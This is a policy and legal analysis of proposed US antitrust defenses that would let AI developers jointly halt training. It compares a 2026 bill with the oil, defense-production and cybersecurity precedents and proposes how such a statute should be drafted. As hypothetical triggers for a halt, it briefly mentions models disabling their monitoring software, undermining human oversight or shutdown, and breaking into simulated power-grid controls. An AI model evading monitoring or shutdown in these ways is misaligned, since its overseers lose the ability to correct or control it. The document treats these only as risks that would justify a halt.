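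If the companies had obtained approval for a joint slowdown and followed the rules, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that the companies acted for the purpose of injuring competition. The plaintiffs can currently accept that the safety concerns are real without doing much harm to their case. Under section 252, this would be a serious concession, because they would then have to argue that the companies' purpose was still to injure competition, even if they had a good reason for it.

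## The 2026 attempt to pass an antitrust exemption for AI companies

Members of Congress were trying to protect AI developers from antitrust suits three months before Amodei asked for a waiver. In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, offered an amendment to what appears to be the House version of the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that might never get a vote on their own. On July 13 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the Senate version. Ten days later they expanded it and introduced it as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led the effort in the House.

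All three versions have the heading "antitrust exemption", but they would create something closer to the oil companies' defense, which a company has to prove in court.

### Talking about a delay, or agreeing to one

Each version protects two kinds of cooperation. Companies may share information about certain AI security risks and help each other deal with them, for example by lending staff or software. They may also cooperate on delaying or limiting AI, including its training, but the drafters changed how far this second protection goes.

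Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) protects companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for reducing risk through delay. The Senate amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has the same wording. Read literally, the text lets rivals discuss a joint training halt but doesn't protect the halt itself. Companies could argue that the halt is protected too, because they must notify the government of the "proposed coordinated delay" beforehand, which would be an odd requirement if the delay remained illegal.

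A separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would explicitly protect companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, so a training halt could qualify.

The sponsors said very little about this. Their press release, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), is mainly about Chinese espionage, especially distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). None of the supporters it quotes mentions a delay. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2025 and now works on competition policy at American Compass, praised the bill for limiting the risks of information sharing. The sponsors' one-page summary, Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats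 and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists only sharing threat information and assistance in its column on what companies could do. A reader has to infer the rest from a note that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action".

The bill had broad support, including from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But it's hard to know how many of its supporters also wanted rival developers to be able to jointly stop training.

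### How the defense would work

The separate bill lists six kinds of risk:

- a country such as China steals, distills or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure;
- AI makes it much harder for people to oversee it or shut it down;
- AI improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
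- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that could lead to one of them or would benefit such a country.

Suppose three developers find that their newest models keep disabling the software that monitors them, and they agree to stop training for three months. Their agreement fits the fourth category. Before stopping, they would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that identifies the risk and the scope of the halt. They would not need an answer, so they could stop training the same day.

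The bill exempts the notice from disclosure, so the public would not see it. Section 252, by contrast, requires the Attorney General to approve oil companies' plans in advance.

If a customer sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Other purposes could account for only an insubstantial part of what they did. This would be hard to prove, because a three-month halt saves a lot of money on computing, and a plaintiff could cite an email from a finance director welcoming the savings as evidence of another purpose. Section 252 protects oil companies much better, since their opponents have to prove a bad purpose. The AI bill also revives the good-faith test that several agencies criticized in 1975.

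The bill therefore gives companies broad freedom to act but sets strict requirements for what they must prove. A cautious company might not rely on the defense because it couldn't be sure of proving its motives years later, while a less cautious one could start a halt without anyone checking it first.

The sponsors emphasized that price fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts would stay illegal. But the clause that preserves these bans applies only to information sharing, not to delays. This gap probably doesn't matter for price fixing, which would fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. It might matter for boycotts, because an agreement to limit the "use" of AI could include refusing to supply certain customers.

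The drafters also changed the Attorney General's role. Under the two defense-bill amendments, companies would have no exemption if the Attorney General "determines" that they are acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. That determination alone could remove the defense, perhaps even in a private suit. Under the separate bill, the Attorney General must seek an injunction in court. The court can grant one if the companies fail to prove their defense, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is likely to increase AI security risks overall.

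An Attorney General could use this second ground against a training halt by arguing that it would let Chinese developers catch up with American ones. If a court agreed, it could end the halt, but the developers would still have a defense against claims for damages.

### What became of it

The Senate ordered the Schiff-Banks amendment to "lie on the table", which meant that senators could call it up later. It was one of more than 100 amendments listed that day. In mid-September Gold reported that senators had "secured" a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, but also described it as something they had "sought". This suggests that the bill no longer included the exemption by then, though it is unclear why.

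It is also unclear whether the House adopted Latta's amendment. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee. Congress was still working on the legislation in early December, so it could in principle still add an exemption.

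The separate bill went to the Judiciary Committee in each chamber, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* and *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*. It had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors in the House, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

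### The companies' request and the "moat-digging" charge

Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but AI companies appear to have requested more. In October, Law360 reported that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Regulators could only have promised not to bring cases of their own.

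FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded to the general idea on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay. At a Georgetown University event, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would be barriers to entry that protect companies already in the market. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. But by October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (a "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out).

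If Congress required every developer of a large model to spend $50 million on safety tests, and also gave the four biggest developers an antitrust exemption to agree on how fast to improve their products, the two measures together could come close to creating a legal cartel. The testing requirement would keep small companies out, and the agreement would mean that the big ones no longer had to outdo each other. Either measure alone would leave some competition.

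The companies can reasonably reply that an exemption alone would do little to protect them from competitors. If four leading developers stop training and a fifth doesn't, the fifth catches up. Developers that sincerely wanted a safe slowdown would therefore also want rules that bound everyone else. As Ferguson says, a would-be cartel would ask for both the exemption and the rules, but an honest company would too, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

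The charge is also weaker against the July bill than against the companies' broader request, because the bill contains no safety rules that could keep anyone out and small developers could use the defense too. The critics' concern is still a good reason to object to the bill's procedure. If the leading developers designed a halt to hurt a newcomer, the newcomer would have no right to see the notice, and the plan would not have needed government approval.

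### Does fear of antitrust suits prevent useful cooperation?

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security, is the most detailed argument for the bill. It is an advocate's case, since its writers had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the bill's sponsors. They argue that a researcher who finds a weakness likely to affect a rival's model should be able to warn the rival immediately. The company's lawyers can't easily authorize such warnings in advance because the legal answer depends on the facts. A busy researcher may not think it worth asking them.

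Their best evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. He testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Each company sees only part of the problem, so when one developer blocks a group of fraudulent accounts, the people behind them can move to another that doesn't know what to look for. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 such accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

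Just Security also gives a reason to protect joint delays. A developer can slow distillation by first releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This does little good if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone, because a Chinese lab can distill that one instead. The developers would have to limit their releases together, and a court might well treat that as an output restriction. Similarly, several companies might want to give the government 90 days to examine a new model instead of 30, but each might fear losing customers if it did so alone.

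These are serious examples, though they concern the release of finished models. A six-month halt in training would be a much larger restriction.

It is also uncertain how much cooperation the law prevents. Much of the evidence comes from companies and advocates that want the exemption. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. According to OpenAI's policy chief, three of the leading developers had been working together for weeks by mid-September without an exemption. Fear of a lawsuit evidently didn't stop them, although it may have limited what they discussed.

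Supporters argue that information sharing is probably lawful but that the law is too uncertain. That argument doesn't apply to a training halt, because an agreement to halt may well be illegal whatever its purpose. Congress would have to change the law to allow it, not just clarify the law. A person could reasonably support the half of the bill that covers information sharing and oppose the half that covers training halts.

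### What the agencies can offer without Congress

Companies that want reassurance about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can change its mind later, but it says it has never brought a criminal case after giving a favorable answer to a company that disclosed all the facts.

The FTC can issue an advisory opinion. If the commissioners issue it, the FTC will not proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith, gave the FTC all the facts, and promptly stops the conduct if the FTC withdraws the opinion. An opinion from the FTC's staff gives less assurance, because the commissioners can still disagree with it.

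Both processes are too slow for a warning about a stolen model, but the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days of getting the necessary information, and they could make the same promise for AI without a new law.

General guidelines would save companies from having to ask each time. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in late 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organizations asked for the new guidelines to cover AI security. As of August, according to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and antitrust experts were still calling for some in November. It is unclear whether the inquiry will produce any.

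Even the old guidelines would not have helped with a halt. Their safety zone covered only collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, which the leading AI developers together would surely exceed, and it excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

None of these tools stops a private suit. If OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained a favorable business review letter in August 2026, the *Buist* plaintiffs could still have sued them in September. The letter might have helped the plaintiffs, because the companies would have described their agreement in writing and the department publishes both requests and answers. The companies could have cited the letter in court to show that they had nothing to hide, but that would not have mattered under the per se rule.

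| Tool | Protection against federal enforcers | Protection against private and state suits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states its present intentions; the letter does not bind the FTC | None |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC normally honors good-faith reliance on the commissioners' opinion; the opinion does not bind the Justice Department | None |
| Joint guidelines | Companies can predict how the agencies will approach a case | None, though a judge may find them persuasive |
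| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | The same exemption, including under state laws consistent with federal antitrust law |
| AI bill of July 2026, if Congress passed it | A defense, but the Attorney General can seek an injunction | A defense, if the company proves good faith and an exclusive purpose |

### The cybersecurity exemption of 2015

The sponsors modeled their bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about hacking attempts because their lawyers warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law was not a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Companies still had to worry about private plaintiffs and state law, and 20 months later Congress passed the Act, which included an antitrust exemption.

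Under the 2015 law, a bank can tell a rival bank which network addresses an attacker is using, and the two can help each other stop the attack. Congress also told courts to promptly dismiss any suit over sharing that follows the law's rules, which is much better for a company than having to prove a defense at trial.

The 2015 law may already cover some information about distillation, such as the network addresses behind fraudulent accounts, because this closely resembles ordinary information about a cyberattack. But the law wouldn't cover a warning that a new model can help design a biological virus, or an agreement to stop training a model.

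The precedent is weaker for joint delays. According to Just Security, the 2015 law may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, and mainly made the rules clearer. Banks that share information about hackers still compete for customers. The 2015 law also specifies that it doesn't permit exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning". The AI bill copies most of that clause but omits these words. Keeping them would have been hard, at least for delays, because a developer's training schedule is that kind of information.

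Congress also let the 2015 law lapse for six weeks in the fall of 2025, and political objections have helped to hold up a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call. *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the same defense bill that the AI sponsors had tried to use. An AI developer could not count on a similar law being in force when it needed one, unless Congress made the law permanent. The July bill has no expiry date.

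### What the Chamber's experts thought

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, asked a group of antitrust experts it had assembled how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, the most common answer was that companies needed no exemption but that guidance would help, and "virtually no one" wanted Congress to write a special exemption.

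The published answers are useful evidence of the arguments but poor evidence of how many people accept them. The Chamber chose which answers to publish, printed seven without names, and did not state how many experts replied. One of the two options it gave the experts was that "an exemption *or* guidance" was needed, so a vote for that option could mean either.

One respondent pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organization could handle safety concerns under existing law. A third, who favored guidance, noted that agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That is an advantage when the technology changes every few months, because statutes can be slow to change. Congress took 14 years to extend the oil companies' defense to stock drawdown.

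But this flexibility also makes guidance unreliable for the company. A developer that stops training, relying on one administration's guidance, could face a hostile administration before the halt ends.

The expert who praised this flexibility also objected, more fundamentally, that agencies may not be entitled to weigh safety against competition at all. The Supreme Court's 1978 Professional Engineers decision arguably forbids it, and an agency that did so for AI might soon have to do the same for every other worthy cause. If the objection is right, guidance can explain which safety talks are lawful but can't make a general training halt lawful, so supporters of a statute have the better argument on that point.

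### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the accord mentions antitrust.

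Signing the accord gives the companies no antitrust defense. The President cannot waive the Sherman Act by signing a document with them, and the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* that official encouragement is no substitute for the procedure Congress set. The accord could be the start of a voluntary agreement under section 708, but only if the government also followed that section's steps, including a written finding by the Attorney General. The administration evidently did not think the accord had settled the matter, because it was still dismissing the companies' request for an exemption in October.

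The companies probably don't need an antitrust defense for what the White House described, because a company that hires an auditor can keep competing as hard as before. The companies would need a defense if they used the accord's meetings to agree on when to train their next models.

### A ruse, or a job for Congress?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Altman gave this view some support when he said OpenAI could start work without an exemption. If companies can already compare safety tests, with lawyers present and release dates off the agenda, they must want the exemption for another purpose.

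The AI companies do want an exemption for more than safety talks, but Amodei had openly called for an industry-wide slowdown, so "ruse" is a little unfair to him. Hanley and Rao's position is still strong if the aim is only to start useful safety talks now. Structuring those talks carefully reduces their legal risk, while an exemption broad enough for a slowdown would also protect conduct that is much harder to supervise. However, careful structure can't protect companies if they end the talks by agreeing to stop training.

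Others think Congress should set the rules for developers instead of letting them agree on their own. In the week of Amodei's essay and Ferguson's speech, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

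The case for binding rules is that they cover developers that would never have joined a voluntary halt, and that voters can hold Congress responsible for them. One of the Chamber's experts favored this approach because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public on their own. The best reply is that Congress may act too slowly. Amodei warned in September that within as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet, and Congress had taken 20 months to follow up the agencies' statement on cybersecurity, a much less controversial subject. A temporary defense could cover the time before Congress passes binding rules, but it would also reduce the pressure on Congress to pass them, leaving the companies to govern themselves for longer than intended.

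## What an oil-style defense would have to change for AI

The table compares a hypothetical AI statute modeled on section 252 with the two existing defenses and the AI provision that members of Congress tried to add to the 2026 defense bill. The hypothetical statute and the drafting suggestions that follow are this report's own analysis.

| Feature | Section 252 (oil) | Section 708 (national defense) | Defense-bill provision (AI) | Hypothetical AI statute |
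|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None for planning; for allocating oil, the President's finding that the IEA treaty requires it | The President's finding of a possible direct threat to national defense | None, but the conduct must address a listed AI security risk | None for planning; for a halt, an official's published finding that a model has failed a stated test |
| Conduct covered | Developing and carrying out plans for IEA emergency measures | Developing and carrying out agreements that help provide for national defense | Sharing information or assistance, including to coordinate "strategies" for delay | Planning a halt, then stopping training runs above a stated size |
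| Who approves | The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC | The sponsoring official and the Attorney General | Nobody; companies notify the Attorney General and the FTC | The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC and a federal testing office |
| Burden of proof | Company: approval and compliance. Opponent: a purpose of injuring competition | Company: approval, compliance and active supervision. Opponent: a purpose of violating the antitrust laws | Company: good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | Company: approval and compliance. Opponent: a purpose of excluding a rival or raising prices |
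| Records | Full records of meetings and other communications | Transcripts of drafting meetings; officials can inspect company documents | No record of meetings; the notice stays secret | As for oil, but computing records go only to the inspector |
| Duration | Permanent defense; emergency periods of up to 90 days, renewable | Permanent defense; agreements last five years, renewable | No limit | Permanent defense; halts of up to 90 days, renewable only after a new finding |
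| State law | Any similar state law | Any similar state law | State antitrust laws, if consistent with federal law | Any similar state law, whether or not it is stricter than federal law |

The defense-bill column follows Latta's amendment, which the House Rules Committee published in June. Most published proposals for AI start from laws other than the oil statute. The Just Security proposal builds on the 2015 cybersecurity law, and Felstead discusses both that law and the joint research act. He suggests a pause with narrow triggers, a time limit and a review, which comes closest to the statute in the last column.

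The defense would need careful wording to cover state law. The defense-bill provision borrows its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 law, so a state could argue that its own stricter law is inconsistent with federal law and therefore not covered by the defense. The sponsors may have seen the problem, because the separate U.S. Senate bill adds that such laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict." This doesn't settle much, because if a state bans a halt that federal law permits, a plaintiff will say that the two laws conflict. Section 252's phrase, "any similar State law," is simpler and safer.

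### One halt under four sets of rules

Suppose that in January four developers, A, B, C and D, agree on a test of whether a model can break into the controls of a simulated power grid without human help. If any of their models can do this, all four will stop training runs above a stated size for 90 days. They will also exchange records of their computing use and admit an inspector to their data centers. In June, B's model breaks into the controls during the test, and all four developers stop those runs.

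#### Present law

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and customers could all sue. A rival outside the agreement would have more trouble suing, because it would usually gain from the halt. It would need evidence that the four developers had tried to shut it out.

The plaintiff must prove an agreement, which is easy because the developers signed one. The developers could be liable from January, before anyone has stopped training, although customers cannot claim damages until the halt delays something and they can prove their loss. If the court applies the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also show harm to competition. The developers must then justify the halt, which the Professional Engineers decision makes difficult.

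B has the best excuse, because a careful company might have stopped training after such a failure anyway, whereas A, C and D stopped although their own models had passed. But that excuse may not save B much money, because each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the damage. B could end up paying for damage from C's delays.

The computing records would show each developer how close its rivals were to a new model, and a plaintiff could also use the exchange of records as evidence that the four were policing a limit on output. The developers have no special defense for any part of the arrangement, or for breaking their promises to customers.

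#### Section 708

Section 708 helps only if the President starts the process. If the four developers signed their own deal in January and then asked an official to approve it, the talks that produced it would not be protected. They would also need approval before June, which leaves them about as long as FEMA needed in the pandemic.

The same people could sue, although the Justice Department would be unlikely to challenge something the Attorney General had just approved. The developers would have to prove that they followed the approved terms and the rules, and that officials actively supervised them. A private inspector's visits wouldn't be enough unless officials read the inspector's reports and were ready to act on them.

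A customer could defeat the defense by proving that the developers meant to violate the antitrust laws, but that would be hard if they had a signed approval. A more promising argument would be that section 708 doesn't authorize any agreement to stop production.

The customer could also argue that the defense no longer covers omissions, such as not training a model. In 1991, Congress changed the wording from any "act or omission to act" to "any action taken", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A court would probably treat the decision to cancel a training run as an action, so I don't expect this argument to win, but an AI statute should still restore the old words.

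Section 708 does not change foreign law. Developers would also risk liability for broken contracts, because they couldn't be sure that the halt counted as an emergency.

#### An oil-style statute

Suppose Congress had copied section 252 and substituted AI for oil. The Attorney General approved the four developers' plan in January, and in June an official published a finding that B's model had failed.

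Customers could still sue. The developers would have to prove that the plan covered the halt and that they had followed the rules on meetings and records. The customers would then have to prove that the developers acted "for the purpose of injuring competition".

Oil companies that reroute a tanker can argue that any loss of competition was a side effect. Developers who halt training together would have to argue that they reduced competition only as a means to safety, and a court might not accept that this differs from aiming to reduce it. The hypothetical statute therefore bases the defense on whether the developers meant to exclude a rival or raise prices.

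The defense would still have limits. If C's chief executive phones D's on day 88 and they agree to wait another month, the official's finding doesn't cover the extra month and nobody has recorded the call. The defense also wouldn't cover an agreement between A and B not to cut the prices of their existing models during the halt, because that is price fixing.

#### A binding order

Finally, suppose Congress authorized a regulator to order every large developer to stop training for 90 days after a failed test. The developers would report their computing use to the regulator and let its inspectors in, so they wouldn't need to exchange records with each other.

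Customers who sued would have to prove that the developers had privately agreed to something beyond the order, because obeying the same order isn't a conspiracy. The developers would be more likely to sue than their customers. Developer B might sue the regulator over a faulty test, or Developer D might argue that the order exceeded the regulator's powers. The regulator would have to defend the order, but antitrust law probably wouldn't come up.

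A court might strike down the order to halt training after the developers had obeyed it. An AI statute could protect them by copying section 707 of the Defense Production Act but leaving out section 708's restriction on antitrust defenses.

The developers might also need to meet to work out how to comply, for example by agreeing on a common way to measure computing use. The 1978 law on natural gas emergencies is a useful model. Under the U.S. Code's *Miscellaneous provisions*, companies have an antitrust defense for what they do to comply with certain presidential orders and for meetings they hold at the President's request. A federal employee designated by the Attorney General must attend these meetings. The burden of proof is the same as for oil.

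However, the gas companies have a defense only if they acted "solely" to comply with the order. If an AI statute used that word, plaintiffs could cite the money a developer saved on computing as a second motive. A better test would be whether the order required the action, regardless of motive. Even then, the defense would not cover a halt that lasted longer than the order required, or claims under foreign law.

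### Stopping output instead of moving it

The oil companies' cooperation is mainly meant to keep supply flowing, even where their agreement lets them cut production. They cooperate to reduce the harm from an existing shortage, whereas AI developers who halted training together would create the shortage themselves. Customers who would have bought the next model would bear part of the harm, and the benefit would be preventing an accident.

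Congress can solve the legal part of this problem by stating explicitly that the defense covers an agreement to stop training, so that judges don't have to infer this from words about supply. It can also limit the harm by requiring developers to keep selling their existing models, on terms each sets independently.

But the benefit of a halt would be hard to measure however the statute is drafted. Officials can count the barrels of oil that reach Rotterdam, but after a 90-day halt in training with no accident, they may not know whether the halt prevented one. An AI statute should therefore require developers to say beforehand what they will do with the time, such as adding a particular safeguard and repeating the test. If they haven't done it by day 90, officials would at least have a concrete reason to refuse an extension.

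### No treaty and no agency

Section 252 is short partly because the treaty and the IEA already determine when and how governments act, so Congress only had to protect companies that helped.

AI developers have no equivalent of the IEA or its treaty. As Felstead notes, Anthropic acknowledged in its June essay that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. A statute that only protected companies for carrying out an approved halt would not settle who can call one.

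Congress could solve this domestically by having a federal office run the test and publish the result. The office would need its own staff and its own access to unreleased models. If it relied on the developers for both, they would in effect decide when to suspend competition among themselves.

Congress should also avoid tying the defense to a single measure, the mistake that left the oil companies unprotected in 1991. An AI statute that protected only training halts could leave developers unprotected if the next emergency required them to restrict a model already in use. Congress could instead protect planning for any emergency measure the federal office was considering, and require separate approval for each kind of joint action.

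An American statute can't create the international half of the system. A domestic office could decide when American companies stop training, but it couldn't commit other governments to anything.

### Barrels are easier to count than capability

The treaty's trigger is a 7 percent loss of oil supplies. A barrel of oil is the same size everywhere, so governments can disagree about the figures but still know what they are measuring. AI capability has no comparable unit, and a test result can depend on how the testers phrase the task, what tools the model has and how long it can work.

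A fixed definition would also go out of date quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks these systems can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to Felstead. At that rate, the tasks would become 32 times as long in the 20 months that Congress spent on the cybersecurity law.

The best solution is to trigger a halt with a capability test and then keep developers below a stated amount of computing power, which an inspector can check. The figures belong in the plan of action, which officials can change, and not in the statute.

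A limit on computing power is still imperfect. Suppose the plan bans training runs of more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^26, declare it finished, and then start a "new" run of 5 × 10^26 on the same model. Each run is under the limit, but together they use 1.4 × 10^27, so the plan should count all the computing that goes into a model. Even then, better training methods could produce a more capable model with less computing, so someone would have to revise the limit regularly.

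The phrase "reasonable contemplation" lets oil companies take steps their plan doesn't list. It would be riskier in a halt because developers could stop more work than officials had approved and claim that the plan implied it. The AI statute should allow unlisted steps that help carry out the halt, such as using a second inspector when the first is ill, but not unlisted limits on what a developer may train or sell.

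### Leaders, followers and newcomers

A halt is likely to help some developers more than others, and who benefits depends largely on how the plan defines a "larger" training run. Suppose developer A's largest run so far used 100 units of computing and developer D's used 20. If no developer may exceed its own record, A can train another model with 100 units while D is limited to 20. If the limit is 100 for everyone, D can use the halt to catch up.

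The common limit is fairer, but it may be less safe. If B's failed model also used 100 units, D could build a model just as dangerous during the halt. Officials could set the limit at 60, which would leave D some room to grow, or let D go higher if its model passed the test at several points during training. Either choice would sacrifice safety or competition.

The administration's "moat-digging" charge, reported by Law360, is strongest here. Section 708 has rules on open meetings and representative membership. It also requires the Attorney General and the FTC to study whether its use strengthens monopolies or harms small businesses, and the Attorney General must report at least once a year. For 90-day halts, requiring a report after each one would make more sense than requiring one each year.

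An AI statute should have three further rules:

- The federal office, and not a competitor, decides whether a model has failed.
- Participants may not refuse to supply computing power or existing models to a company because it stays out of the plan.
- Each developer gives its computing records only to the inspector, who tells the others whether it complied but not what it was building.

These rules would make it harder to use a halt to exclude a newcomer, but the leader could still keep its lead for another 90 days. Drafters could address that only by keeping halts short and making them hard to renew.

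### Developers in other countries

The oil companies could rely on other IEA governments to have treaty obligations of their own. No similar obligations would support a halt by four American developers. In testimony that Just Security cites, the head of the Frontier Model Forum estimated that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A 90-day halt could use up half to three-quarters of the remaining lead.

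The arithmetic may overstate how much of their lead American developers would lose. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly by distilling American models, and they can't distill a model that nobody has trained. A halt might therefore slow them down too, though they could also spend the time on their own research. Nobody can know in advance how much of the lead would remain.

Congress could let foreign developers join a plan and use the defense in American courts. It could also make a halt end early if inspectors or intelligence agencies found that an outside developer had passed the limit. That provision would reassure the participants, but it would let one company abroad end the halt for everyone.

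The main problem is that an American defense, however it is drafted, gives a foreign company no reason to stop training and no protection under EU law. Solving this would take agreements with other governments. The defense could then help American AI companies carry out an obligation their country had already accepted, as section 252 did for oil companies.

### What carries over from oil

The oil system's most useful feature for AI is that companies can plan before an emergency but act only during one. Developers could use the same protection to agree on a test, decide how to save a half-finished training run so they can resume it later, and learn how an inspector would check their records. They could also hold a rehearsal in which inspectors check computing use for a week while everyone keeps training.

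Even people who oppose a halt could support the part of the defense that covers planning one, because planning doesn't reduce output. But the government has to finish the work, which took 12 years for oil, so an AI statute should give officials a deadline for the first plan.

It also makes sense to keep the requirement for a federal official at the meetings. Section 252 accepts any full-time federal employee, while the natural gas law requires someone the Attorney General designated. The gas rule is better for AI because the most worrying remark at a meeting about training might be a casual one about release dates. The official should bring an engineer, because an antitrust lawyer may not realize that asking about a rival's chip use is a way to learn when its model will be ready.

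Some discussions would have to be private, because a public transcript on how a model breaks into a power grid could help criminals. Section 708 lets officials close meetings for such reasons, but anyone who thinks officials have improperly withheld a record can ask a federal court in Washington to review the decision. An AI statute should copy both rules.

#### Revocation

Revocation under section 252 applies only to future conduct, and the same rule would suit a training halt well. The government could end a halt that was doing more harm than good, and developers would keep their defense for the months before the revocation.

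A halt also needs a grace period after approval ends. If the Attorney General revokes approval on day 30, the developers will still be idle on day 31. Section 708 does not protect any "act or omission" that occurs after an agreement ends, so a plaintiff could argue that each idle day was a new violation. Restarting a large training run can also take time. When an emergency ends, oil companies normally get up to 90 days to finish what they have begun. AI developers might get two weeks, during which each would decide alone whether and when to resume, and they should not be allowed to discuss it with each other.

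#### Contracts for computing power and new models

A developer that stops training may breach its contracts with customers and with the companies that supply its computing power. A copy of section 252's contract defense would work much better for the customer contracts than for the computing contracts.

Suppose developer A has promised a software company a new model by August 1, and the halt delays it until November. A should have a defense for the delay, because it can't both join the halt and deliver on time. But the customer should be able to cancel and get back what it has paid for the new model. The defense also shouldn't excuse A from keeping its existing model running, since the halt doesn't prevent that.

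Suppose A has reserved 100,000 chips from a cloud company at $2 per chip per hour, which comes to $432 million over 90 days. If the contract defense let A stop paying, the cloud company would bear the cost of a halt it never agreed to. A would also save that money by halting, which would make its motives look worse.

So the defense should generally not excuse a developer from paying for computing power it has already reserved. The cloud company should have to try to rent the idle chips to someone else. If it rented out three-quarters of them at the same price, A would owe $108 million instead of $432 million. A could also use the chips itself to serve customers or test safeguards.

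This rule would be hard on a small developer, which might go bankrupt while a larger rival easily paid its bills. Congress could let small companies postpone payment, or have the government share the cost of a halt it had approved. Congress should also make the contract defense available whenever the antitrust defense covers a halt, which the oil statute still doesn't do for stock releases.
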